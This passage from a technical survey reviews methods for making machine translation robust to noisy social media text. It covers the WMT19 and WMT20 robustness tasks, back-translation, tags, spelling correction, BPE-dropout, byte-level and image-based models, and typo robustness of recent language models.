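Here s₁ and s₂ are the negative log probabilities that the two models assign to the pair, so low values mean a plausible translation. If both are 1, the score is 0.37. If one is 1 and the other 3, it falls to 0.02. Post and Duh discarded pairs that scored below 0.1 and added about 1.9 million of the others. They tested the result on Reddit comments and on a general WMT test set:

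| Training data | General test (BLEU) | Reddit test (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament and news commentary | 32.7 | 27.9 |
| With MTNT pairs | 32.6 | 32.9 |
| With selected general pairs | 36.4 | 33.7 |
| With both | 37.2 | 39.9 |

The general pairs improved translation of Reddit text slightly more than the Reddit pairs did, and they also improved translation of other text. But there were about 35 times as many general pairs, so each Reddit pair helped far more. Post and Duh didn't test the same data without the filter, so the 5.8-point gain shows the value of more data, not of the filter.

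### Tags and back-translation

When a few thousand Reddit sentence pairs are mixed with millions from other sources, a model can easily learn to translate everything in the style of a parliamentary speech. A tag at the start of each source sentence marks which kind of text follows. Zheng and colleagues, from Baidu and Oregon State, used one tag for clean data and another for MTNT.

They also used back-translation to make more noisy source text. For a French–English system, they reversed the MTNT pairs and trained a model to turn the fairly clean English translations back into Reddit-style French. They then ran it on about 2.2 million other English sentences. The results on the original MTNT test set show how much the tags mattered:

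| Training | English–French | French–English |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, no tags | 33.4 | 34.5 |
| With back-translation, no tags | 33.7 | 34.3 |
| All pairs, with tags | 36.3 | 38.7 |
| With noisy back-translation and tags | 38.4 | 41.0 |
| With five models combined | 40.4 | 42.3 |

Tags added three to four points, and back-translation added another two, but only in the tagged system. Tags also improved the model that generated the noisy text, so they may have helped both directly and through that text.

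Back-translation was common among the leading systems. *Improving Neural Machine Translation Robustness via Data Augmentation* (2019) describes a system that used no clean untranslated text and expanded the noisy parallel data in other ways. It placed fourth from French to English with a case-insensitive score of 43.8 BLEU, five points below Naver Labs.

The Japanese results were less consistent. Murakami, Morishita and colleagues (2019), in *NTT's Machine Translation Systems for WMT19 Robustness Task*, raised Japanese–English from 11.9 to 14.0 BLEU by adding back-translated Reddit comments during fine-tuning. The method didn't help English–Japanese translation, probably because the synthetic pairs were of poor quality. Dabre and Sumita (2019), in *NICT's Supervised Neural Machine Translation Systems for the WMT19 Translation Robustness Task*, also tried back-translation, without satisfactory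 results. Back-translation depends on a reasonably good model in the reverse direction, and the Japanese systems were much weaker than the French ones.

### Fine-tuning on Reddit text

The Prague team's experiment is a useful warning about gains measured on weak systems. The team took a large Transformer, trained it on general parallel data and back-translated news, and then fine-tuned it on MTNT. *CUNI System for the WMT19 Robustness Task* compares the effect with that of fine-tuning the organisers' baseline:

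| System and direction | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, English–French | 21.8 | 29.7 | 7.9 |
| Baseline, French–English | 23.3 | 30.3 | 7.0 |
| Prague, English–French | 34.0 | 36.6 | 2.6 |
| Prague, French–English | 39.9 | 42.1 | 2.2 |

The Prague system beat the fine-tuned baseline even before it trained on any Reddit pairs. The team suggests that a sufficiently strong model may be robust to the kind of noise in MTNT without fine-tuning.

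The benefit of training on MTNT pairs doesn't always shrink as systems improve. Before it trained on Reddit text, Naver Labs' large French–English Transformer was almost as good as Prague's, and it gained 4 points from MTNT pairs with tags. At Johns Hopkins, the same pairs added 5.0 points to the smaller system and 6.2 to the one with more general data. A developer should therefore measure the benefit on the system they intend to use.

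MTNT has far fewer pairs for Japanese than for French, and fine-tuning on so few can make a model memorise them. Fine-tuning raised the score of Murakami and colleagues' system by 1.2 points from English to Japanese but lowered it by 0.3 from Japanese to English. To reduce this risk, Dabre and Sumita tried *mixed fine-tuning*, which continues training on general and Reddit pairs together and repeats the Reddit pairs until both kinds are equally frequent. Their English-to-Japanese score rose from 10.5 to 13.4, but their Japanese-to-English score fell from 9.6 to 9.2. Post and Duh used ordinary fine-tuning but checked the model every 50 updates and stopped early. All ten of their fine-tuned Japanese models improved, by 1.7 to 3.2 points.

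Anyone who fine-tunes on MTNT should first reshuffle its training and validation data. The Prague team noticed that every validation sentence begins with "Y" or a later character, which suggests that the two parts were split from one alphabetically sorted file. The standard training set therefore has few sentences that start with "You", which are common on Reddit. The split also makes validation scores unreliable, but the test set doesn't have this problem.

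### Placeholders, injected noise and ensembles

Most of the thousands of emojis hardly ever appear in parallel data. With a *placeholder*, the model doesn't have to learn them. A program replaces each emoji with the same special symbol, the model copies the symbol into the translation, and the program then restores the original emoji. Murakami and colleagues also did this for Japanese emoticons and for the ">" that marks a quotation on Reddit.

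Their placeholders added 1.4 BLEU points from Japanese to English and 0.7 from English to Japanese. Of the 34 affected sentences in the MTNT test set, 17 in each direction, they found that 23 had improved and one was worse. Introducing placeholders during fine-tuning didn't work, so they have to be in the training data from the start. Dabre and Sumita's system, which had no such treatment, always omitted emojis from its output.

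Results with injected noise were much less impressive. The FOKUS team dropped and doubled letters in its Japanese–English training data and finished last in that direction. This says little about the noise itself, because the organisers' report gives no comparison without it. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Neural Machine Translation with Multi-task Learning*, ran a better test. Their Carnegie Mellon system had a standard encoder for the noisy sentence and two decoders. The first decoder rewrote the sentence in clean French, and the second used both versions to write the English translation. In the notation used earlier, with noisy source x′, clean source x and translation y, training maximised

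½ log p(x | x′) + ½ log p(y | x′, x)

Each training example therefore needed all three texts, and the team produced the missing ones by machine translation. To find out whether the extra decoder helped, they also gave the synthetic noisy sentences to an ordinary Transformer:

| Model | Original MTNT test | 2019 test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean training | 22.0 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary, with synthetic noisy text | 24.6 | 27.1 |
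| Two decoders, with synthetic noisy text | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| Ordinary, fine-tuned on MTNT | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Two decoders, fine-tuned on MTNT | 31.7 | 32.8 |

The extra decoder made no difference on the original test. It helped on the 2019 test, but after fine-tuning on real Reddit pairs, the ordinary model was better on both tests. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their gains came mainly from the noisy training data. When they read the outputs, they found that the first decoder often "corrected" the wrong thing and the second mostly ignored it. In a sentence about playing on a "pc", the first decoder changed "pc" to "peloton", and the final translation was "If you play on pellets".

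*Ensembles* helped every team that reported their effect. An ensemble averages the probabilities that several separately trained models assign to the next unit. Murakami and colleagues gained 0.8 to 0.9 points from four models, and Zheng and colleagues gained 1.3 to 2.0 from five. The method is not specific to noise, and it multiplies the computation needed for every translation.

### How the winning system worked

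Naver Labs combined nearly all of these methods:

1. Filter the training data as described above. This removed 12% of the French–English lines. The Japanese data seemed cleaner and got only the language check.
2. Convert everything to lower case and add a marker after each unit that had capitals. "TASTY" and "tasty" then consist of the same units, and only the markers differ.
3. Replace emojis, user names and the names of Reddit communities with placeholders.
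4. Add noisy copies of some training sentences. The team collected real variants such as "georgous" from Reddit and wrote rules for common mistakes, such as "your" for "you're" and the French "sa" for "ça".
5. Back-translate Reddit comments and, for most directions, readers' comments on news sites.
6. Put two tags before each source sentence, one for the collection it came from and one for its type: real, back-translated, noisy or reversed. When translating the test comments, use the tags for MTNT and real text.
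7. Train the Transformers and combine four of them, or six for English–Japanese.

The team found tags about as effective as fine-tuning and easier to manage. One model can still translate general text if the user leaves out the MTNT tag. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* lists the BLEU score on the 2019 test after each stage:

| Stage | English–French | French–English |
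|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Large Transformer on filtered general data | 37.0 | 40.9 |
| With MTNT pairs and tags | 39.0 | 45.0 |
| With back-translation and injected noise | 41.0 | 47.0 |
| With four models combined | 41.4 | 47.9 |

### How much of the gain was robustness to noise

From French to English, about 15 points of the 22-point gain came before the system trained on any Reddit pairs, as did about 15 of the 19 points from English to French. Some of the English–French gain may not reflect better translation. The French references used curly apostrophes and angled quotation marks, while the training data mostly had straight ones. Changing the marks in the output to match the references raised Naver Labs' score by 5 points.

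The stronger general models also improved on edited text. Before fine-tuning, the Prague system beat the baseline by 12.2 BLEU points on Reddit comments and 10.1 on news from English to French, and by 16.6 and 14.0 from French to English. If the extra two or three points on Reddit roughly measure increased robustness, robustness accounted for a small part of the total gain. But BLEU points on different texts aren't strictly comparable, and the relative improvement over the baseline was considerably larger on Reddit than on news.

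The next few points came from training on Reddit data, from which a model learns misspellings as well as jargon, names and a casual style. MTNT has no clean versions of its source sentences that would separate these effects. Post and Duh argue that a robustness task also needs a general test set, because otherwise it becomes a domain adaptation task and a system could improve on Reddit by getting worse on other text.

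Naver Labs found that its special treatment of capitals, its placeholders and its injected noise had little or no effect on BLEU. Li and colleagues, however, conclude that the top systems needed methods aimed at noise to improve further. Their evidence comes mostly from particular kinds of words, such as words in capitals, which Naver Labs handled much better. The Prague system left "QUI VA PARTOUT" in French, while Naver Labs translated it as "THAT GOES EVERYWHERE".

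Both findings can be right, because these problems were rare. The Naver team counted 5 emojis and 36 unusually capitalised words in an MTNT test set of about 20,000 words. Fixing all of them would barely change the average, but it would matter a lot to someone who writes a whole message in capitals. NTT's larger gains from placeholders are probably related to the emoticons and quotation marks in Japanese comments, though variation between training runs may have contributed.

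### The 2020 task

The second edition asked how well a general system copes with text of an unfamiliar kind. Specia, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*, report 59 submissions from 11 teams for English–German and English–Japanese. Constrained systems could train on the data for that year's news translation task, and there were two phases:

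- In the *zero-shot* phase, teams translated the test sets without any information about where the text came from or any training examples of that kind.
- In the *few-shot* phase, they received a small set of relevant pairs, about 10,000, to adapt their systems. They had a single week to do so, according to *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021).

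The first of the three test sets contained about 1,100 English comments by Wikipedia editors for each target language. To make it difficult, the organisers ran about 7,000 comments with labels such as "toxic" or "insult", plus 10,000 others, through one of their own translation models. They then chose comments that contained idioms or whose machine translations seemed to add offensive words, lose names or emojis, or reverse the sentiment. They acknowledge that this may favour comments that were hard for that model. Professional translators wrote the references from scratch.

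The second test set had new Reddit comments, 1,376 in English and 997 in Japanese. The third had 5,609 German sentences to translate into English, taken from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech. These sentences were written transcripts averaging fewer than eight words, so they tested robustness to a change of domain much more than to noise.

For the human evaluation, three professional translators rated 400 outputs per system and test set from 1 (incomprehensible) to 5 (fully correct, with the style preserved). If they gave a rating below 3, they also marked whether the translation contained a *catastrophic error*, one that changes the meaning in a critical way. They chose the most serious type from this list:

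- toxicity that the source doesn't contain
- a risk to health or safety
- a mistranslated name
- a reversed negation
- a reversed sentiment
- a wrong number, unit, date or time
- another critical error

The references went through the same process, as a rough upper limit.

### Scores and catastrophic errors in 2020

These are the BLEU scores of the main systems. Online-B is an anonymised commercial service, and only Naver Labs took part in the few-shot phase:

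| System | Wikipedia, English–German | Wikipedia, English–Japanese | Reddit, Japanese–English | Reddit, English–Japanese | Common Voice, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPO | 42.9 | 19.1 | 15.2 | 17.3 | 43.3 |
| Naver Labs, zero-shot | 42.2 | 22.5 | 13.3 | 16.2 | 44.7 |
| Naver Labs, few-shot | – | 25.4 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 45.4 |
| Online-B | 48.0 | 25.4 | 14.3 | 18.8 | 44.3 |

The next table has one row per test set and gives the average human rating and the share of sentences with at least one catastrophic error:

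| Test set | OPPO | Naver Labs, zero-shot | Naver Labs, few-shot | Online-B | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, English–German | 2.36 / 66% | 2.31 / 69% | – | 2.67 / 49% | 3.51 / 23% |
| Wikipedia, English–Japanese | 2.27 / 70% | 2.50 / 59% | 2.70 / 51% | 2.61 / 54% | 3.75 / 23% |
| Reddit, Japanese–English | 2.93 / 45% | 2.74 / 49% | 2.87 / 46% | 2.69 / 50% | 3.76 / 18% |
| Reddit, English–Japanese | 3.00 / 37% | 2.64 / 49% | 2.82 / 36% | 2.88 / 42% | 3.95 / 16% |
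| Common Voice, German–English | 3.47 / 6% | 3.25 / 9% | 3.51 / 6% | 3.66 / 6% | 3.86 / 4% |

Across the systems that people rated, the share of sentences marked as having a catastrophic error was 49% to 76% on Wikipedia comments, 36% to 51% on Reddit and 6% to 15% on Common Voice. These figures are unreliable as absolute rates, because raters also marked catastrophic errors in up to 23% of the professional translations. Specia and colleagues suspect that some raters misunderstood the guidelines and, for example, may have marked an offensive translation as an error even when the source was just as offensive. One rater out of three also seems to have been enough for a sentence to count. The most common label by far was "another critical error", which included sentences that a system had copied instead of translating. The rates are more useful for comparing systems on the same test set.

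BLEU was a poor guide to the human ratings this time. The correlation was 0.97 for English–German Wikipedia comments but only 0.52 to 0.79 elsewhere. On Japanese–English Reddit comments, Online-B was in the top group by BLEU but had the lowest human rating. The eTranslation team noted that its models scored better on the noisy text than on ordinary news, and inferred that diverse training data had already made them robust. Its BLEU score on the Wikipedia comments was 41.9, but its human rating was 2.33, and 63% of its sentences had catastrophic errors.

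The few-shot data raised Naver Labs' BLEU scores by 0.7 to 2.9 points and improved its human ratings in all four directions. The gain on Wikipedia comments is surprising, because the English–Japanese training examples came from Reddit. But OPPO, which did nothing specifically for robustness, got the highest rating for English–Japanese Reddit comments without using any of these examples. Its system combined back-translation, an ensemble and a program that reordered the candidate translations.

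Only two teams made a particular effort to improve robustness, and both tried synthetic noise. *Naver Labs Europe's Participation in the Robustness, Chat, and Biomedical Tasks* (Bérard, Nikoulina and colleagues, 2020) describes a German–English model for several domains. According to Specia and colleagues, the Naver team altered source sentences and varied how words were split. This helped with noisy text but did not improve robustness to new domains.

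*LIMSI @ WMT 2020* (Abdul Rauf, Rosales and colleagues, 2020) used *adapters*. These are small layers inserted into a trained model, which developers can train on one kind of text without changing the rest of the model. An adapter trained on ordinary web text worked better than one trained on synthetic noise. This suggests that adding noise is a poor substitute for varied training data. The 2020 test sets combined many other difficulties with typos, though, so synthetic noise could still help with typos themselves.

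### Methods still in use

Data filtering is still standard. WMT's organisers, for example, published quality scores with their 2025 training data. Researchers also still fine-tune on real user-generated content. The Chinese–English model for social media posts described earlier is a recent example, and it relies on machine-made translations much as back-translation did. Researchers were still training language models on text with altered letters in 2025 and 2026, though mostly for tasks other than translation.

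Research on adapters continued after the shared tasks. In *Multilingual Domain Adaptation for NMT* (2021), Cooper Stickland, Bérard and Nikoulina studied how to combine separate language and domain adapters. In *Multimodal robustness for neural machine translation* (2022), Zhao and Calapodescu trained adapters for user-generated content, speech recognition output and scanned text. Their system determined how to combine these adapters during translation.

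With language models, instructions can now partly replace tags and placeholders. A prompt can state that the text is an informal post and that user names should stay unchanged, as in the experiments with Gemma. The model may not follow these instructions, so when user names must be preserved exactly, it is still safer to use a program that removes them before translation and restores them afterwards.

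## Changing the input: correction, characters, bytes and images of text

A spelling corrector rewrites misspelt words before translation, much as a placeholder replaces an emoji, without changing the translation model. Other methods leave the spelling alone and change how the model takes in text, so that one wrong letter changes its input less.

### Correcting the text before translation

In a correction pipeline, one program corrects the noisy sentence x′ and the translation system translates the result. Because the two programs are separate, a developer can put a corrector in front of a commercial system they can't retrain. They can also read the corrected text to find out which program made a mistake.

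The main risk is that the system will faithfully translate a wrong correction. Suppose someone types "My hamd hurts" and the corrector changes it to "My ham hurts". A French system will then probably produce "Mon jambon me fait mal", a fluent sentence about ham. Without the corrector, it might have inferred from "hurts" that the word was "hand". An ideal system would consider every clean sentence x that the writer could have meant:

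p(y | x′) = Σ p(y | x) × p(x | x′)

The pipeline keeps only one x and discards the others, even if the corrector gave one of them nearly the same probability.

Peters and Martins tested two correctors for English. One, JamSpell, is a conventional spelling checker that uses sequences of three words and processes more than 10,000 tokens per second on a laptop. The other, mT5-Large, is a 1.2-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to correct spelling. It uses a longer context and can produce words that aren't in any dictionary, but it is much slower and sometimes invents text.

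They put an error into every word of a clean test set and used chrF to measure how closely the corrected text matched the original:

| Error in every word | No correction | JamSpell | mT5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 40.0 | 75.5 | 85.8 |
| Missing letter | 47.0 | 63.5 | 83.2 |
| Doubled letter | 68.2 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
| Wrong key | 45.7 | 78.0 | 87.9 |

JamSpell had the most trouble with missing letters, which are common in real misspellings, so a test that used only swapped letters would overstate its accuracy.

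When at least half of the words had errors, the neural corrector raised the English–French score of the older OPUS-MT model by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB-200 and TowerInstruct gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction than without it. On clean text, mT5 never lowered scores by more than 0.11 points, and JamSpell never lowered them by more than half a point.

Real Reddit comments gave a different result. These are the COMET scores for English–French on MTNT:

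| | OPUS-MT | NLLB-200 | TowerInstruct | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 77.51 | 79.20 | 80.65 | 81.33 |
| JamSpell | 76.42 | 78.09 | 79.17 | 79.68 |
| mT5-Large | 76.41 | 77.88 | 79.34 | 80.16 |
| Best of the three for each sentence | 78.65 | 80.11 | 81.59 | 82.16 |
| Fine-tuned on MTNT, no correction | 79.37 | 80.85 | – | – |

Both correctors lowered every system's score by at least one point. MTNT has only about 2.2 misspellings per 100 English words, so a corrector has far more chances to do harm than to help. A corrector that fixes 70% of the misspellings makes about 1.5 improvements per 100 words, but wrongly changing 1.6% of the correct words would cancel these out, if a wrong change does as much harm as a right one does good. Reddit comments are full of names, slang and gaming terms, which a corrector trained on other text can easily mistake for errors.

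### Correcting only some sentences

The neural corrector improved 29.2% of TowerInstruct's translations and worsened 34.5%. JamSpell affected fewer translations, improving 9.4% and worsening 23.8%. The row "Best of the three" in the table comes from an *oracle*, which picks the highest-scoring translation of each sentence. The oracle gains about a point because it keeps the helpful corrections and rejects the harmful ones.

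Nobody could use this oracle on new messages, because it needs the reference translation to choose. It also overstates the possible gain, because two equally good translations usually have slightly different COMET scores and the oracle always takes the higher one.

With TowerInstruct, the oracle gained 0.94 points, so the neural corrector's helpful changes added at most 0.94 points to the average. Overall, the corrector lowered the average by 1.31 points, so if its helpful changes added the full 0.94, its harmful ones took away 2.25. A practical program that accepted every helpful change would therefore have to prevent at least 58% of the damage to break even.

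Quality estimation could be used to choose between the two translations, but it is unclear which source the scorer should receive. With the corrected source, "My ham hurts", it will rate the translation about ham highly, while with the original it has to infer what "hamd" means. A simpler rule is to accept a correction only when the corrector's confidence score is very high, and to keep a list of names, product codes and known slang that it must not change. The developer would still need a sample of their own messages to choose the confidence threshold.

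Fine-tuning did better than even the oracle for the two models Peters and Martins fine-tuned, so a developer with thousands of translated messages of the right kind should probably fine-tune first.

### Correction with newer models

Some recent correctors are themselves translation models. *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning mT5 with the original text as the source and its normalised version as the target. The corrector can then learn the conventions of a particular kind of writing if there are enough normalised examples.

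Correction can still help recent translation systems in languages other than English. *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) reports a test of Google Translate, GPT-5.1, NLLB-200 and a Tencent model on 997 Hausa sentences. All four translated the corrected text better than the noisy text, but not as well as the original. In one case, the score fell from 0.812 on the original text to 0.689 on the noisy text and rose to 0.717 after correction, which recovered about 23% of the loss. Some corrections changed the meaning of a phrase, and the systems then mistranslated it.

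Correction did not help GPT-3.5 in English, so the Hausa result may reflect how much less Hausa text there is to learn from. But the two studies used different noise, which could also explain the difference.

A language model can also correct and translate in one step. Nishimwe and colleagues note that language models tend to normalise non-standard text without being instructed to, and that a prompt can ask for both tasks at once. The model still has the original wording while it translates, so an uncertain correction is less likely to do harm. It can also preserve the writer's style if the user wants. A separate corrector that changes "sooo" to "so" removes the emphasis before the translation model receives the sentence.

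### How much noise changes the model's units

The remaining methods try to limit how much a typo changes the units that the model receives. The size of that change depends on the model and the language. Peters and Martins counted the average number of units per word before and after adding keyboard slips:

| Language | OPUS-MT | NLLB-200 | TowerInstruct | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.25 → 2.71 | 1.40 → 2.20 | 1.42 → 2.47 | 1.24 → 2.23 |
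| Portuguese | 1.29 → 2.62 | 1.53 → 2.21 | 1.88 → 2.55 | 1.71 → 2.34 |
| Korean | 1.75 → 2.93 | 2.03 → 3.02 | 6.37 → 7.44 | 4.17 → 5.12 |

In English, the number of units more than doubled for OPUS-MT and rose by 57% to 80% for the others. Longer input also takes more time to process, so noisy text is slower to translate as well as harder.

TowerInstruct splits clean Korean words into more than six pieces on average, so an error changes the split relatively little. After letter swaps in every word, its clean and noisy pieces overlapped by 50%, compared with 28% for NLLB-200. But TowerInstruct was slightly less robust to swaps when translating from Korean, with a COMET-slope of −26.2 compared with −22.9 for NLLB-200. A stable split evidently doesn't make a model robust if the model is also weak in the language.

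### Random splits during training

BPE-dropout keeps the subword vocabulary but trains the model to assemble words from pieces. During training, the program skips each possible merge with a probability of, say, 10% at every step. The word "unrelated" might be one unit the first time, "un + relat + ed" the next and "u + n + relate + d" after that. The translation stays the same, so the model learns that these sequences mean the same thing. After training, the program splits words normally.

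In *BPE-Dropout*, Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita tested the method on text in which a program had deleted, inserted or replaced a letter in about 10% of the words. The models had not trained on any added misspellings. These are the BLEU scores without and with BPE-dropout:

| Training data | Clean test | Misspelt test |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, 4.5 million pairs | 27.4 → 28.0 | 24.5 → 26.0 |
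| German–English, 4.5 million pairs | 32.7 → 34.2 | 29.7 → 32.0 |
| English–French, 4 million pairs | 33.4 → 33.9 | 30.3 → 32.1 |
| English–French, 16 million pairs | 34.4 → 34.8 | 31.2 → 32.9 |

The method improved translation of clean text and reduced the loss from misspellings by 28% to 44%. It also made the model's internal values for similarly spelled units more alike, which may help the model recognise a damaged word.

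Translation took only about 3% longer with the larger vocabulary. Training often took longer too, but by widely varying amounts. The English–French model with 4 million pairs needed 600,000 batches instead of 100,000, while the English–German model needed 501,000 instead of 468,000. With the largest dataset, random splits on both sides lowered BLEU from 34.4 to 33.7, so the paper recommends using random splits only on the source side for large datasets.

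The benefit may be limited to misspellings. Niu and colleagues found no gain from BPE-dropout on the Reddit comments in MTNT, and splitting words at random can't teach a model what an unfamiliar abbreviation means.

### Characters and bytes

A character-level model reads one character at a time, and a byte-level model reads the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Cyrillic letter takes two. When "development" is misspelt as "develpoment", only two of its eleven bytes change, whereas a subword model may receive four units instead of one. Reading smaller units does not guarantee robustness, since the character models that Belinkov and Bisk tested in 2017 also failed on misspelt text.

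*Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?* (Edman, Sarti and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pretrained models, the byte-level ByT5 and the subword-based mT5, after fine-tuning both for translation on 400 to 4.5 million sentence pairs. With 400 pairs, the largest ByT5 was up to 10 points better on chrF++, a score based on characters and words. With 4.5 million German–English pairs, it was 1.2 points better on chrF++, and the difference in COMET was not statistically significant.

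ByT5 was also better than mT5 at copying. When Edman and colleagues replaced names with random strings of letters, ByT5 copied 91% of them correctly after training on 400 pairs, while mT5 copied 25%. Even with 250,000 pairs, mT5 reached only 71%. Accurate copying could be useful for messages full of usernames and product codes.

The drawback is that ByT5 is slower than mT5. The largest ByT5 translated 1.17 sentences per second on one graphics processor, while mT5 translated 6.23. Training was also four to five times slower.

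In direct tests on noisy text, bytes have a smaller advantage than one might expect. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 language models that differed only in how they split text, then tested them on multiple-choice questions in five languages, which native speakers had altered in realistic ways. The byte-level model lost 22% of its accuracy on average, close to the overall average of 24%. It lost only 4% on English spelling and grammatical errors, against an average of 11%, but 14% on a broader English category that included typos, scanning errors and odd spacing, against an average of 15%.

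The most robust model, with a loss of 17%, used TokenMonster, a subword method that limits the number of ways a word can be split. However, this model was less accurate on the unaltered questions.

Altıntaş and colleagues also found that decorative letters, such as letters in circles, lowered accuracy by 53% on average. One model's accuracy fell by only 11%, because its tokeniser first converts such characters to ordinary ones, a standard procedure called Unicode normalisation. Any developer can add this step before translation, as long as the translation doesn't need to keep the decoration.

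### Faster byte-level models

Newer designs are meant to avoid the extra computation that long byte sequences require. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) describes a model that groups bytes into patches. A small network predicts the next byte, and a new patch begins where the prediction is uncertain. The main network processes whole patches, which average about 4.5 bytes, roughly the length of a subword unit.

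The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version and a comparable subword model on the same data. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short text, the patch model scored 80.6 on clean text and the subword model scored 79.1. With noise such as missing letters and random capitals, they scored 64.3 and 56.9. Llama 3.1, a subword model trained on 16 times as much data, also scored 64.3 on the noisy text. So a subword model can become equally robust on this test, but it may need far more training data.

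The patch model also translated clean text into English slightly better, averaging 14.0 BLEU over 27 languages, compared with 12.1 for the other model. Much of the gain came from languages that both models translated badly. The score for Bengali rose from 4.7 to 12.7, while German rose only from 41.3 to 42.0.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Byte Language Models* that, with suitable training, byte-level models consistently outperformed subword models as model size increased. The models also learned by themselves to gather information at positions that resemble boundaries between units. Byte-level models still need much more computation than subword models because their sequences are longer.

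Wexler and Hopkins (2026), in *A Pilot Study of Autocompleting Tokenizers*, removed bytes that a small model could easily predict. This shortened English–French source sentences by nearly a third without making the translations worse. Typos are hard to predict, so noisy text would presumably shrink less.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) proposes keeping ordinary subword units but building the model's initial values for each unit from its bytes. This gives the model information about spelling without lengthening the sequences it processes.

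ByT5 remains a common reference point in translation. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026), for example, describes it as particularly suitable for languages with little data.

### Images of text

People can read "rea11y" because the digit 1 looks like the letter l. Salesky, Etter and Post (2021), in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, built a translation model that uses this kind of visual information:

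1. Draw the source sentence as a greyscale image.
2. Cut the image into overlapping vertical strips.
3. Use a small image-processing network to turn each strip into a list of values.
4. Give these values to an ordinary Transformer, which writes the translation in subword units.

A letter swap changes only the strips around it, and two characters that look identical produce identical strips. The models trained on about 200,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. The table gives BLEU on clean text and after a program altered every word to which the noise could apply:

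| Source language and noise | Subword model | Image-based model |
|---|---|---|
| German, swapped letters | 33.6 → 1.9 | 35.1 → 25.9 |
| French, swapped letters | 36.7 → 2.4 | 36.2 → 22.0 |
| Arabic, added diacritics | 32.1 → 1.7 | 31.6 → 25.2 |
| Russian, Latin letters that look Cyrillic | 25.4 → 1.6 | 25.0 → 22.0 |
| French, digits for letters | 36.7 → 0.3 | 36.2 → 0.7 |

The image-based model handled most of these changes well, but neither model could translate text in which every word had digits in place of letters. A "4" doesn't look much like an "a", and readers mostly understand the substitution by convention.

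The robustness comes from the images rather than from the overlapping strips. Salesky and colleagues also trained a model on overlapping three-letter sequences without turning them into images. With half of the German words altered, this model scored 10.8, compared with 29.4 for the image-based model and 13.1 for the subword model.

They also ran Google's spelling checker on the altered text before translation. This raised the subword model's score on French swaps from 2.4 to 23.8, but didn't help at all with German swaps. In German it lowered the image-based model's score from 25.9 to 14.1, so correcting the input can harm a model that would have handled the errors by itself.

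On real French Reddit comments the advantage disappeared. The image-based model scored 26.3, the subword model 26.4 and a character-level model 26.7. On Japanese comments the image-based model led 5.2 to 4.3, but both scores are too low to be useful. The German image-based model was 2.2 points better than the subword model on noisy text, but it was already 1.5 points better on clean text.

BPE-dropout may be the better choice at realistic noise levels. In the same study, it outscored the image-based model on clean German (36.7) and clean French (38.1). For Russian look-alikes and Arabic diacritics, it still scored higher when 10% of the words were noisy, and the image-based model did better only at higher rates. The best image-based models also took about twice as long to train as the subword models.

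Researchers have since built larger image-based models, but mainly for tasks other than translation. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 307 million parameters on 16 languages and tested them on tasks such as classifying sentences and analysing grammar. The largest averaged 76.1, against 78.2 for XLM-R, an older subword model trained on about 100 languages and much more text. The image-based models did better on low-resource languages that differed greatly from both models' training languages. On four scripts that neither had trained on, XLM-R scored close to chance. Kesen and colleagues didn't test translation, so the evidence for image-based translation still comes largely from small models from 2021.

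### When each option is worth its cost

The choice depends mainly on whether the developer can train the translation model, and on what kind of noise their users produce:

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The text contains decorative letters | Unicode normalisation | The decoration is lost |
| An older system that can't be retrained, and many plain typos | A spelling corrector, after a test on real messages | Wrong corrections, especially of names and slang |
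| A strong language model and a major language | No separate corrector | None |
| A subword model that the developer is training anyway | BPE-dropout on the source side | Longer training |
| Very little parallel data, or many codes and names to copy | A byte-level model such as ByT5 | Translation five to six times slower |
| Frequent look-alike characters that rules can't fix | An image-based model, as an experiment | Training a special model, with little evidence of gains on social media text |

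The table omits slang and abbreviations because none of these methods supplies their meaning. A model has to learn it from examples of how people use them, either in fine-tuning data or in the much larger training data of a language model.

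## How well current language models translate noisy text

Many of the experiments described so far used models that few people would use today. Newer models lose much less quality when the source text contains typos, although the developers of open models mostly did nothing special to achieve this. Slang, tone and languages with little training data were harder for the models researchers had tested by 2025.

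### Typing errors in eight directions

Peters and Martins posted their study in 2024 and published it in July 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. They took edited sentences from FLORES-200, a standard test set, and translated them between English and each of German, French, Korean and Portuguese. Before each run, a program added one of four kinds of typing error to a fixed share of the words.

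On clean text, the small OPUS-MT models were never more than four COMET points behind the best system. The noise separated them clearly. The table gives the average COMET-slope over the eight directions, which is roughly the number of points a system would lose if every word had an error:

| Error | OPUS-MT | NLLB-200 | TowerInstruct | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | −67.2 | −20.9 | −23.1 | −6.8 |
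| Missing letter | −59.7 | −19.5 | −19.1 | −8.0 |
| Doubled letter | −45.4 | −4.0 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Wrong key | −66.9 | −23.9 | −28.7 | −9.7 |

GPT-3.5 was the most robust system in 31 of the 32 combinations of error type and translation direction. It was weakest on Korean, with a slope of −20.9 when translating text with swapped letters into English, compared with −3.8 to −6.8 for the same error in the other seven directions.

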